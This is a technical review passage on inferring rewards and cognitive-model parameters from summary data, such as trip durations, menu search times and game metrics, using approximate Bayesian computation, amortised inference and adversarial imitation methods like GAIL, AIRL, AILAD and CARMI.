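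Gleave and Toyer note that feature matching agrees exactly with maximum likelihood only if outcomes in the data occur at their true rates, which is a reasonable approximation for large datasets. Ziebart and colleagues suggest in a footnote reducing the effect of luck by running the fitted policy in the environment and using the results to improve the feature estimates. With unlimited data the luck averages out, so using only totals makes the estimate less precise but doesn't make the reward less identifiable.

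### The missing-information identity

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski derive a likelihood for arbitrary summaries. If the maximum entropy model holds and outcomes are certain, we can also calculate what a summary σ loses. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, give the gradient for a broad family of distributions that includes this model:

E_θ[φ | σ] − E_θ[φ]

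A learner given only a summary doesn't know the expert's actual features, so it substitutes the features it expects from the summary and its current weights. The log-likelihood is concave with a full record, so any peak is a global maximum, but with a summary it can have several separate peaks.

Orchard and Woodbury had already studied the information lost in 1972. Orchard and Woodbury, in *A Missing Information Principle*, began with blood groups, where a test shows that someone is type A but not whether they carry two A genes or one A and one O. They proved that the information in complete data equals the information in what we observe plus the information lost. In the maximum entropy model, a full path's information about θ is Cov(φ), the covariance matrix of the feature totals, so

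information in the summary = Cov(φ) − E[Cov(φ | σ)]

An information matrix measures how sharply the likelihood distinguishes nearby weights. If it is invertible, its inverse divided by the number of trips approximates the variance of the estimates. Cov(φ) measures how much the features vary between trips, and the subtracted term measures how much they vary between trips with the same summary. The difference is the covariance of E[φ | σ], the observer's best guess at the features given the summary. A summary is therefore more informative the more this guess varies with the summary's value.

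This identity separates what the summary loses from what cannot be learned even from a full record. If some combination of features has the same total on every path, as with potential shaping, its variance in Cov(φ) is zero and full paths cannot determine its weight. If a combination varies between paths but the observer's best guess at it is the same for every summary, the summary has lost all the information about it.

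### Recording only the duration

Now suppose that the observer records only how long each of Alice's commutes takes, as in Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's original example, and that half of them take 30 minutes. The probabilities of park, street and motorway are proportional to e^w, 1 and e^(10c). For half the trips to take 30 minutes, we need

e^(10c) = 1 + e^w

Any pair of weights that satisfies this equation fits the durations equally well. Two such pairs imply quite different behaviour:

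| Weights | Park | Street | Motorway | Trips of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, c = 0.069 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| w = 2, c = 0.213 | 44% | 6% | 50% | 50% |

The durations show that c is positive, so Alice dislikes time on the road, but her park share could be anywhere between 0 and 50%.

The gradient can't help the learner choose between the two pairs. With w = 0, the learner assumes that half of the 30-minute trips went through the park, which gives an average scenery of 0.25, exactly what its model predicts. With w = 2, it assumes that 88% of them did, which gives 0.44, again as predicted. The gradient is zero in both cases, so the learner keeps whichever weights it started with.

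The missing-information identity gives the same result. With features ordered as scenery and minus minutes, to match the weights w and c, the matrices at w = 0 and c = 0.069 have these entries:

| Entry | Full record | Lost | Left in the durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| w with w | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| w with c | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| c with c | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The determinant for the full record is 0.1875 × 25 − 1.25² = 3.125, so both weights are identifiable. The determinant for the durations is 0.0625 × 25 − 1.25² = 0, so the matrix has rank one and the durations determine only one combination of the weights. Near this point, raising w by a small amount and c by a twentieth of that amount leaves the likelihood almost unchanged.

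The rank is one because a duration can take only two values. After a 30-minute trip the observer's best guess for scenery is 0.5, and after a 20-minute trip it is 0. The two guesses lie on a line, so they vary in only one direction. More generally, a summary with n possible values in a single environment can determine at most n − 1 weights.

Orchard and Woodbury point out that an information matrix without full rank requires extra restrictions on the parameters. For example, if other evidence showed that c = 0.1, the equation would give w = 0.54. We could then infer her taste for scenery from the durations, but the answer would be only as reliable as the value of c.

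### Moving house

Alice then moves to a house from which the park route takes 40 minutes, while the street still takes 30 and the motorway 20. If her tastes stay the same, the two pairs of weights now predict different durations:

| Weights | 40 minutes (park) | 30 minutes (street) | 20 minutes (motorway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, c = 0.069 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| w = 2, c = 0.213 | 8.6% | 9.7% | 81.7% |

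Each duration now corresponds to one route. The log ratio of 20-minute to 30-minute trips is 10c, and the log ratio of 40-minute to 30-minute trips is w − 10c, so the observer can solve for both weights. If the true values are w = 0 and c = 0.069, a thousand durations from the new house give an estimate of w with a standard error of about 0.15. Even an unlimited number of durations from the old house would not give a separate estimate of w.

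The observer could manage with just the old durations and how often she takes 20 minutes from the new house, because that frequency rises steadily along the curve of weights that fit the old data.

A summary needs to change when the feature of interest changes and the other features stay the same. At the old home, switching from the street to the park changes the scenery but not the duration, so timing a million commutes to the second would still leave w and c on the same curve. The two yearly averages for scenery and minutes would determine both. A researcher who knows the available paths can check this before collecting any data, by choosing plausible weights and calculating the information matrix for each proposed summary.

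## How can a reward be inferred from one summary per episode?

We could calculate the probability of each duration by hand for Alice's three routes, but most environments have far too many paths. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore developed methods that work for any environment a computer can simulate and any summary function it can run. They describe these methods in full in a 2018 journal paper.

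The observer has one summary per episode, the summary function σ and an MDP with unknown parameters θ, and wants to find the posterior P(θ | summaries), or at least the most likely θ. Usually θ holds the reward weights, but it can include anything else in the MDP, such as how long an action takes. The expert follows an optimal policy π_θ for the true θ, though the same formulas work for a soft-optimal expert.

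### The exact likelihood

Under the parameters θ, a full path ξ has probability

P(ξ | θ) = P(s₀) ∏_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) T(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

An observer who has only a summary must add up this probability over every path that could have produced it. If σ_i is the record of episode i, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

L(θ) = ∏_i Σ_ξ P(σ_i | ξ) P(ξ | θ)

where P(σ_i | ξ) is the probability that path ξ gives the record σ_i. With complete records only one path fits each episode, and the formula becomes the usual likelihood of Bayesian IRL.

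The sum is hard to compute because it has so many terms. In the grid worlds that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used for testing, the agent has four actions at each step, which makes about 17 million possible sequences of 12 actions and about 280 trillion of 24. Random outcomes add more paths. The observer can ignore any path that σ rules out, such as one of the wrong length, but still has to find all the others.

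If a summary contains only the start cell and the number of steps, the observer can update the probability of being in each cell one step at a time, recording how much probability reaches the goal at each step. The work grows in proportion to the length of the path, because paths that meet in a cell can be treated together from then on. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's exact method sums over whole paths, so it takes longer than necessary for this summary. But the step-by-step method requires known transition probabilities, and it fails for summaries that depend on the path in more complicated ways.

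### Replacing the sum with simulations

The sum over paths is an average of P(σ_i | ξ), weighted by how probable each path is. The observer can estimate this average by solving the MDP for θ and simulating M paths ξ₁, …, ξ_M with the resulting policy. Simulation produces each path with probability P(ξ | θ), so to estimate the sum we divide each sampled term by that probability:

(1/M) Σ_n P(σ_i | ξ_n) P(ξ_n | θ) / P(ξ_n | θ) = (1/M) Σ_n P(σ_i | ξ_n)

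The path probabilities cancel. If σ is deterministic, this leaves the fraction of simulated episodes whose summary matches the real episode's summary. The observer only has to sample transitions, without writing down their probabilities, and the sets of states and actions no longer need to be finite.

This Monte Carlo estimate breaks down when no simulated path matches a record, because one unmatched episode makes the whole product zero, however well θ explains the others. For example, a 13 × 13 grid has 48 edge cells, so 1,000 simulated paths from random edge cells include only about 21 from each, and a path length with a probability of 2% will often be missing. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski add 1/M to each episode's likelihood to keep the product above zero. The correction disappears as M grows, but at M = 1,000 it gives every impossible record a probability of 0.1%.

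### Comparing whole datasets

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) compares sets of summaries instead of matching individual episodes. For a given θ, the observer simulates as many episodes as there are in the real dataset, summarises them with σ and measures how far the simulated summaries are from the real ones. The observer chooses the discrepancy function δ used for this measurement. Because the simulations are random, each θ gives a distribution of discrepancies d_θ.

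If δ is zero only when the two datasets are identical, then P(d_θ = 0 | θ) is the exact likelihood. Since identical datasets almost never occur, ABC accepts any discrepancy up to a threshold ε:

L_ε(θ) = P(d_θ ≤ ε | θ)

A small ε keeps the approximation close to the exact likelihood but requires more simulations, because fewer are accepted. ABC needs only draws from σ, whereas the Monte Carlo estimate needs the probability P(σ_i | ξ).

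Kangasrääsiö and Kaski call this approach "IRL through imitation learning" because it evaluates a reward by how well its optimal behaviour reproduces the data. It extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching to whatever aspects of behaviour appear in the summaries. But δ can discard information that σ kept, such as the spread of times if δ compares only their averages.

### The search loop

Each evaluation is expensive, so it would be wasteful to try values of θ on a fine grid. The algorithm instead builds a cheap statistical model of the discrepancy, called a surrogate, and uses it to decide where to look next. The ABC version repeats these steps:

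1. Propose a value of θ.
2. Solve the MDP with that θ by reinforcement learning.
3. Simulate episodes with the resulting policy.
4. Summarise them with σ.
5. Compute the discrepancy from the real summaries.
6. Add the result to the surrogate.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a regression model that predicts the discrepancy μ(θ) at untried values of θ and gives a standard deviation s(θ) for each prediction. The next proposal is the θ that minimises μ(θ) minus a multiple of s(θ), with an adjustment to keep proposals in the same batch from being too close together. This rule favours values where the predicted discrepancy is low or the prediction is uncertain. The exact and Monte Carlo versions use the same loop but model the log-likelihood instead of the discrepancy.

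After the last round, the algorithm sets ε to the lowest predicted discrepancy and computes

L(θ) ≈ Φ((ε − μ(θ)) / s(θ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior.

With this choice of ε, the best value of θ always gets a likelihood of 0.5, even if it fits the data badly. A value whose predicted discrepancy is two standard deviations higher gets about 0.02. A narrow posterior therefore shows that other values fit worse, but not that the model is right.

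### Terrain preferences from path lengths

In the grid-world tests, an agent starts on a random edge cell and walks to the centre. Random walls of two or three types of terrain cross the grid, and entering a cell carries a penalty between 0 and 1 for each terrain it contains. Every step adds a further penalty of 0.05, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. The observer knows the map but sees only the start cell and the number of steps, and must infer the penalty for each terrain.

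The exact, Monte Carlo and ABC methods did not differ statistically significantly over 30 repetitions, either in the errors of the inferred penalties or in predictions of new path lengths. All three did better than random guessing. This comparison used grids of 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 cells, and the researchers left out paths of more than 12 steps, 3% and 7% of the data, to keep the exact method feasible. The approximate methods also recovered the penalties on larger grids. But the true penalties were evenly spaced and the same in every repetition, partly to make them easier to identify, so the tests give little evidence about terrains with similar penalties.

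In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Modelling Human Decision-making based on Aggregate Observation Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) found that ABC outperformed the exact method. They suspected that matching overall behaviour is more robust than matching local transition probabilities. That comparison used the single most likely θ. The 2018 experiments used the mean of the likelihood because some likelihoods were broad, and a broad likelihood can peak far from the true value. This change may explain why ABC's advantage disappeared.

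In a typical example with two terrains, the data identified the ratio of the penalties well but left their scale uncertain. Scale affects the agent's route only because each step has a fixed cost. To avoid a penalty of 0.33, the agent will take a detour of up to about six steps. If no detour on the map is that long, the agent already avoids the terrain whenever it can, and doubling both penalties would not change its route. The ratio matters whenever the agent has to cross one terrain or the other. The path lengths identified both penalties on some maps and neither on others.

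### Searching a menu

The test with real people used data from an earlier experiment in which 21 participants searched for a target item in drop-down menus of eight items. In the model, an agent looks at items one by one, then either selects one or declares that the target is absent. It loses reward for every millisecond, and receives a large reward for a right answer or a large penalty for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning finds the best search strategy given the limits of the agent's eyes and memory.

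*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) first used ABC to fit only the duration of a fixation, the time the eye rests on one spot. With the original value of 400 ms, taken from the literature, the model predicted an average search time of 1.49 seconds, but the observed average was 0.92 seconds. ABC estimated the duration at 244 ms, and with that value the model predicted 0.93 seconds.

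The predictions were good on average but badly wrong for the 10% of searches where the item was absent. In those searches, the predicted times were four to six times too long, and the simulated users made 6.0 fixations when real users made 1.9. The researchers then changed the discrepancy to compare the two kinds of search separately. They also extended the model with a delay for selecting an item, a chance of remembering the whole menu and a chance of seeing neighbouring items in peripheral vision. The table shows the results as each feature was added.

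| Model | Time, item absent | Time, item present | Fixations, absent | Fixations, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 490 ms | 970 ms | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Original model, refitted | 1500 ms | 770 ms | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| With selection delay | 1300 ms | 1000 ms | about 6.0 | about 3.1 |
| With memory as well | 570 ms | 980 ms | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| With peripheral vision as well | 640 ms | 1000 ms | 2.0 | 2.2 |

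Memory made the biggest difference. The fitting used only times, so the improvement in fixations is some evidence that people remember the menus. It is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the researchers had examined the eye-tracking data before they proposed the extra features.

The 2018 study applied a similar model to the same dataset and inferred a full posterior for the fixation duration, the selection delay and the probability of remembering the menu. The summary was again the completion time and whether the item was present. The most probable fixation duration was about 260 ms. In the posterior, better memory or a shorter selection delay could offset longer fixations, since both reduce the total time. Memory and selection delay were not noticeably correlated. The delay applies only when the user clicks an item, so it cannot compensate for memory in searches where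 the item is absent.

With the most probable parameters, the model predicted 430 ms for absent items and 980 ms for present ones, against observed averages of 470 and 970 ms. It predicted 1.4 eye movements for absent items and 3.1 for present ones, against an observed 1.9 and 2.2. These predictions are about a quarter too low for absent items and 40% too high for present ones, though Kangasrääsiö and Kaski described the eye movements as an approximate match in a conference talk.

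The earlier estimates suggest what went wrong for present items. The 2018 study estimated a selection delay of 50 ms, while the last model in the table had a delay of 290 ms and fixations of 280 ms. If we multiply the number of fixations by their duration and add the delay, we get about 905 ms for the earlier model and 855 ms for the later one. Eye movements make up most of the remaining completion time. A user who looks twice and clicks slowly therefore takes about as long as one who looks three times and clicks quickly, so we can't distinguish them by completion time alone.

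The match in times is therefore poor evidence that the model correctly describes how people search. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski report the model's eye movements only for the most probable set of parameters, so it is unclear whether other probable values would have predicted people's eye movements correctly. If some would, the summary contained too little information to identify them, and recording the number of fixations would help. If none would, the model itself is wrong, and no additional data would fix it.

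The study also provides little evidence of what users wanted. Fixation duration and selection delay count as reward parameters because time spent reduces the reward, but the researchers set the rewards for right and wrong answers by hand. The balance between speed and accuracy, the closest thing in the model to a user's goal, was therefore an assumption.

### What the method costs

Every proposed θ requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. In the 2016 study, solving each problem took six hours, and fitting the largest model took 37 hours on 100 processors. Fitting models to five individuals took another 22 hours per person. In the 2018 study, training took five million practice searches for each of 1,000 proposals, or five billion in total.

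The solutions are also imperfect. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues trained the original menu model three times with identical settings, it learned different search patterns, probably because several strategies are almost equally good. The simulated data then vary for reasons unrelated to θ. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest that starting from the policy for a nearby θ could save time, but this might also carry over a strategy that is only nearly optimal.

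The method works for only a few parameters. Going from two terrains to three raised the number of proposals from 200 to 600, and Gaussian processes become unreliable in high dimensions. The method could not infer a reward with 50 features unless most of the variation lay along a few combinations of those features.

The observer also has to know σ and choose δ. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest training a classifier to distinguish simulated data from real data and using its success as the discrepancy. This approach resembles the adversarial methods for learning from end-of-episode metrics.

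### Training a network in advance

Much recent work replaces the search with a neural network that learns to do the inference. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes the common approach, neural posterior estimation. A researcher draws many values θ_b from the prior, simulates data x_b for each, and trains a network q to give a high probability to the θ_b that produced each x_b:

maximise Σ_b log q(θ_b | x_b)

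Among simulations that gave the same data, the values of θ follow the posterior, so a sufficiently flexible network learns the posterior. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, illustrates this with a thrown ball. The posterior over the angle for a throw of 13 metres has two peaks, because a steep throw and a shallow one can land in the same place.

This is called amortised inference because the computation needed for training is spread over all later uses. *Amortized Inference with User Simulations* (Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee, 2023) applied it to models of typing, menu selection and pointing. Earlier methods took hours or days per user, but a trained network gives a posterior in less than a second. *Deep Learning for Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Stevenson and Arruda, 2026) describes the same advantage for large groups, because one trained estimator can be used for every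 participant.

Amortising the posterior does not by itself reduce the computation each simulation needs. If each training example requires solving a separate decision problem, that computation only moves to training. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this criticism of a 2023 method that solves many problems with different rewards and learns the joint density of rewards and demonstrations. The 2023 method can handle only very small problems.

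One solution is to train a single policy that takes θ as an input. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2025) train a network that returns the best action in perception and movement tasks for any setting of the unknown parameters, which include a person's uncertainty, prior beliefs and costs. Where the best action has a known formula, the network and the formula gave very similar posteriors. The network removes the need to solve a decision problem for each proposed θ, but it was tested on tasks simpler than a menu search, where each glance affects the next. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) also combines a learned policy with an amortised posterior, but for designing experiments rather than modelling people.

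*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) avoids the planning problem in another way. Its method proposes Q-values and works out the reward from them, which takes far less computation than the reverse. The method uses full demonstrations. An observer with summaries could in principle also propose Q-values and simulate the policy they imply, but there is one Q-value for each state-action pair, which is far too many for a Gaussian process to search.

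A network can also replace the hand-picked discrepancy. In the supplementary material to *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, an encoder converts any number of trials, in any order, into the same fixed-size set of features. It learns which features help to predict θ, so nobody has to decide in advance whether to compare means or standard deviations.

The researcher still has to decide what the encoder should learn. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) also trains encoders to predict the posterior mean, and one of its tests is a model of eye movements. In some settings, weighting this extra objective heavily made the estimates of individual parameters more accurate but the joint posterior worse. That would be a poor trade-off for the menu data, where the main finding was how the parameters offset one another.

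*Active Sequential Posterior Estimation for Sample-Efficient Simulation-Based Inference* (2024) notes that many of these methods need large numbers of simulations and scale poorly with the number of parameters. It reduces the number of simulations by choosing the most useful parameter values to simulate, and tests this on a high-dimensional problem, estimating travel demand from traffic data. However, choosing simulations for one dataset gives up some of the benefit of a network that works for everyone's data.

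All of these methods still require knowing σ, and even small differences between simulated and real records must be dealt with. *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) infers a learning rate and a response threshold for each participant. Its real and simulated records often differed in length, so the researchers filled the gap with average response times. *Log2Motion* (2026), which uses a simulated body to reconstruct hand movements from a phone's touch logs, handles the problem more directly by running the phone's software in an emulator. The emulator serves as σ because it logs the simulated finger's touches in the same way as real ones.

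Changing the model usually means training a new network. This is a drawback because the menu study's most informative results came from comparing four versions of its model. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) presents CogFormerV2, a network trained on whole families of decision models that can also adapt to new families. It covers binary, multiple-choice and continuous responses. Researchers would still have to generate the training simulations for a model that plans a sequence of actions.

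*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) argues that inferring a user's parameters in real time is difficult even with amortisation. Its system skips this inference and adapts an interface directly to the user's performance, using a strategy learned from simulated users. That may be better for someone who only wants a good interface, but it doesn't reveal anything about the user's reward.

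A researcher has to collect different data to narrow the posterior, and amortisation can help to choose them. *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023) trains a policy that selects each new pointing task based on earlier results, for models that can be simulated but have no computable likelihood. For the menu study, a similar policy might choose menus that users have never seen, which would rule out memory as an explanation for short search times. The researcher must still be able to run experiments, so this approach cannot help when only an old log of completion times survives.

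## Can a reward and a policy be learned together from end-of-episode metrics?

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's method solves a new reinforcement learning problem for every reward it tries. Another approach alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy, so that a single training run produces both. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble did this for a video game in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (2023), using only seven numbers from each game a person played.

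Designers at the game company Ubisoft want to know how people will cope with a new level before many have played it. An agent trained only to win is a poor guide, because people play in different styles and a level may be hard for some styles and easy for others. During production, studios have little data on human play, and most of it consists of metrics such as the number of shots fired. AILAD, a method developed with Ubisoft, adapts earlier techniques that need full trajectories so that they can learn from these metrics instead.

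### Adversarial imitation with full trajectories

AILAD descends from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One neural network, the generator, produces artificial examples, such as images. Another, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(x) that an example x is real. The discriminator trains to classify examples correctly, and the generator trains to make it fail. If real examples have density p(x) and generated ones have density q(x), the best possible discriminator is

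D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

When the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, D is one half everywhere.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applies this idea to behaviour. In its method, GAIL, the generator is a policy and the examples are state-action pairs. In each round, the agent acts, the discriminator learns to tell the agent's pairs from the expert's, and the policy then improves using −log(1 − D) as its reward, which is high for pairs that look like the expert's. Each round changes both networks only slightly, so GAIL never has to solve a complete planning problem for a fixed reward.

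A policy is determined by how often it produces each state-action pair, so if even the best discriminator cannot tell an agent from the expert, the agent has copied the expert's policy. In tests with simulated bodies, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. However, GAIL needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

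GAIL's discriminator is not a usable reward once training is over. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, it ends up at one half for every state and action, so it rewards everything equally. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, had already described a remedy. If we can calculate the generator's density q(x), we can fill it in and train only the rest of the discriminator:

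D(x) = exp(f(x)) / (exp(f(x)) + q(x))

The best f is log p(x), which depends on the expert and doesn't change as the agent improves. Finn and colleagues show that when x is a whole trajectory, this procedure is equivalent to a sampling-based form of maximum entropy IRL.

Fu and colleagues found that training a discriminator on whole trajectories worked badly in practice, because it easily overfits. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant", the resulting agent scored 461, compared with 1,359 for one trained with GAIL. They therefore applied the discriminator to single steps instead, in a method called AIRL.

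When AIRL learns from single steps, the best learned function f is log π(a | s), where π is the expert's policy. This rewards the expert's own actions and transfers poorly to new environments. AIRL therefore makes the reward depend only on the state and adds a separate term to absorb potential shaping. In a transfer test that disabled two of a simulated ant's legs, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy copied by GAIL. Adversarial training can thus recover a useful reward, but AIRL did so from complete trajectories and by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

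### From steps to metrics

AILAD's discriminator takes as input only the metrics of a finished game, m = σ(ξ), which Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues write as ψ(τ). They rescale each metric by the players' mean and standard deviation. The discriminator has the filled-in form, where q(m) is now the density of the metrics that the agent currently produces. Calculating the density of a whole trajectory can take a lot of computation, but the density of a few metrics is easy to estimate from the agent's stored games.

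At the end of each game, the agent receives the reward

r = log D(m) − log(1 − D(m)) = f(m) − log q(m)

With the best possible f, the reward equals log p(m) − log q(m), where p is the density of the players' metrics and q is the density of the agent's. The reward is positive for results that players produce more often than the agent does, and negative for results that they produce less often.

Suppose half of Alice's commutes take 30 minutes and half take 20, while an agent takes 30 minutes on 20% of its trips and 20 minutes on the rest. The best discriminator gives a 30-minute trip a 71% probability of being Alice's, and the agent's reward for it is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The reward for a 20-minute trip is log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. The agent therefore learns to make more 30-minute trips, until both rewards reach zero at an even split.

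The average of this reward over the agent's own games is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The average reaches its maximum of zero when they are identical. A perfectly trained agent would therefore match the whole distribution of metrics, including correlations between them. For example, if players who shoot a lot rarely heal, a discriminator can learn to detect an agent that often does both.

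To help the agent produce this variety, AILAD draws a vector z of random numbers before each game and feeds it to the policy at every step, so the policy becomes π(a | s, z). A policy can also act randomly without z, but independent random choices tend to average out over a game, so an agent that shoots half the time will usually finish with a middling number of shots. With z as an input, the agent can be aggressive throughout one game and cautious throughout the next.

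### The training loop

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Pre-train the discriminator to separate the players' metrics from synthetic ones.
2. Draw z, play a game with the current policy, and store the game and its metrics.
3. Re-estimate q from the stored metrics.
4. With a fixed probability, update the discriminator.
5. Update the policy on stored games, using rewards from the latest discriminator.
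6. Return to step 2.

Several of these details are meant to stabilise training. Without pre-training, the reward is random at first and can lead the agent to behave quite differently from the players. The discriminator then easily distinguishes the agent's games from the players', and the agent may never produce a player-like game that would earn a high reward.

During pre-training, the researchers also replace the density of the synthetic data with a constant, 0.3. They chose a high value because it makes the early reward more lenient, so the agent gets useful feedback before it plays well.

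They update the discriminator less often than the policy because reinforcement learning needs many games to adapt to each change in the reward. Old games remain useful after a change because the program can recalculate their rewards with the new discriminator. It can keep the metrics for every game because they take up little memory.

### Asking for a style directly

A year earlier, the same researchers had developed CARMI (Configurable Agent with Relative Metrics as Input), described in *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022). It also learns from metrics alone and trains one agent to play in many styles, but its reward is fixed in advance. Its input z contains a target for each metric, and the agent earns reward by getting close to these targets.

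The targets are relative to what human players do on the same level. A target of −1.96 for shots means the agent should shoot as rarely as the 2.5% of players who shoot least. On a new level, the agent's number of shots is therefore a prediction of how often such players would shoot. If designers instead told the agent to shoot exactly twice, they would learn only whether that was possible.

CARMI's agent receives a reward of d_(t−1) − d_t at each step, where d_t is the distance from the targets after step t. It also loses d_T at the end, so its total reward is d_0 − 2d_T. CARMI's agent gets feedback after every action, whereas AILAD's agent is rewarded only at the end of the game.

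An even earlier agent took the weights of a reward function as its input. *UBCL* (2025), a framework for generating diverse player behaviour, notes that reproducing a particular human style was still difficult with this approach because nothing linked the weights to human data. CARMI avoids this problem by taking the desired metrics as input.

However, CARMI's distance gives every metric equal weight. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with nine metrics for speed and one for safety. An agent could earn a good reward by matching the speed metrics and neglecting safety. AILAD's discriminator could identify such an agent from the safety metric alone, and the agent would then earn little reward even if it matched the other nine.

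On the other hand, CARMI's inputs have a clear meaning, so a designer can ask for a player who heals often and rarely shoots. AILAD's z is only a source of variation, so a designer would have to try different values and see what the agent does.

### Twenty-five players and seven metrics

The test game is a turn-based shooter in which three heroes face a group of enemies for up to ten turns. Each hero can move, shoot, stab and use a special ability. The agent has 1,258 possible actions, though many are unavailable at any moment, and it receives the state of the game as 7,414 numbers.

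Twenty-five people each played ten levels in about an hour. The researchers discarded the first level as a tutorial, trained on the next eight (200 sets of metrics in total) and kept the last for testing. Four of the seven metrics counted shots and stabs by and against the heroes. The others measured the use of shields, healing and "empowered" shots, which do extra damage.

The researchers compared the agents' metrics with the players' using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The table gives the average distance over the seven metrics for AILAD, CARMI and versions of AILAD with one component changed.

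| Version | Training levels | Test level |
|---|---|---|
| AILAD | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| CARMI | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| AILAD without z | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Without pre-training | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| With the real density in pre-training | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Discriminator updated as often as the policy | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Discriminator never updated after pre-training | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Without the filled-in density | 0.34 | 0.59 |

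AILAD had the lowest average distance on both sets of levels. According to the paper, AILAD beat CARMI on every metric, but the two tied at 0.32 for stabs on the training levels. A discriminator frozen after pre-training did worse than CARMI's simple distance, so a flexible reward helped only when it kept adapting to the agent.

The margins are small and come from a single test level that 25 people played. The paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars, so we can't tell whether a difference such as 0.52 against 0.55 would recur in another run.

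The averages also don't test one of AILAD's main advantages, its ability to learn how metrics vary together. An agent could match each metric separately but combine them in ways that no player does. The earlier CARMI study measured the distance between joint distributions of five metrics for its agent, and found 0.60 on training levels and 0.78 on new ones. The AILAD paper gives no comparable figure.

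### Matching metrics without winning

The researchers also reported aspects of play that were not among the seven training metrics:

| | Players, training | AILAD, training | CARMI, training | Players, test | AILAD, test | CARMI, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 89% | 66% | 20% | 91% | 56% | 7% |
| Games lost | 0% | 10% | 22% | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| Heroes' health lost | 31% | 55% | 72% | 39% | 70% | 73% |
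| Enemies' health lost | 98% | 91% | 75% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| Distance between heroes | 4.7 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Turns per game | 6.5 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

AILAD was closer to the players than CARMI in every row. Its heroes stayed about as far apart as the players' did on the training levels, although no training metric measured this. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest that matching the relationships between metrics leaves the agent less freedom to differ from players in other ways.

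The agent still won far fewer games than the players. On the training levels, its heroes were hit about as often per turn as the players' heroes, to one decimal place, but lost much more health. Its games lasted longer, and a count of hits doesn't show which hero was hit or how badly. The researchers think more metrics about defence might close the gap. But the agent also didn't fully match the players on the existing metrics, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from missing information and how much from incomplete learning.

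The players won slightly more often on the test level than on the training levels, while AILAD's win rate fell by ten percentage points. A designer using AILAD as intended would have concluded that the new level was harder.

CARMI did better in its original study, with win rates of 68% on training levels and 74% on new ones, against 88% and 95% for the players. CARMI's figures are higher than AILAD's, though the studies used different metrics and divided the levels differently. CARMI also correctly predicted that one of three groups of players would do worse on the new levels and that the other two would do better.

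CARMI's poor result in the 2023 comparison may be partly due to how the researchers chose its targets. In 2022 they drew targets from clusters of real players' results, which tends to preserve realistic combinations. In 2023 they drew each target independently, which can produce impossible combinations, such as very few shots but many empowered shots, when every empowered shot also counts as a shot. AILAD has the advantage of not needing carefully chosen targets, but the comparison probably understates how well CARMI can do with good ones.

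### What kind of reward has AILAD learned?

The function f estimates the logarithm of how common each set of metrics is among players. It measures how closely a result resembles players' results, and a result can be common for reasons other than preference.

Suppose again that Alice cares only about time, and that her reward for a 20-minute trip is 0.69 higher than for a 30-minute one. Half of her trips still take 30 minutes, because two of her three routes take that long. From durations alone, the best f is log 0.5 for both durations, which would suggest she has no preference between them. In the maximum entropy model, even if the true reward depends only on the metrics, f equals that reward plus the logarithm of the number of paths that produce those metrics, up to a constant.

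This error matters when the environment changes. If the city closed the street route, Alice would take the motorway on two thirds of her trips and the park route on the rest. An agent trained with the old f would still aim for an even split between 20 and 30 minutes.

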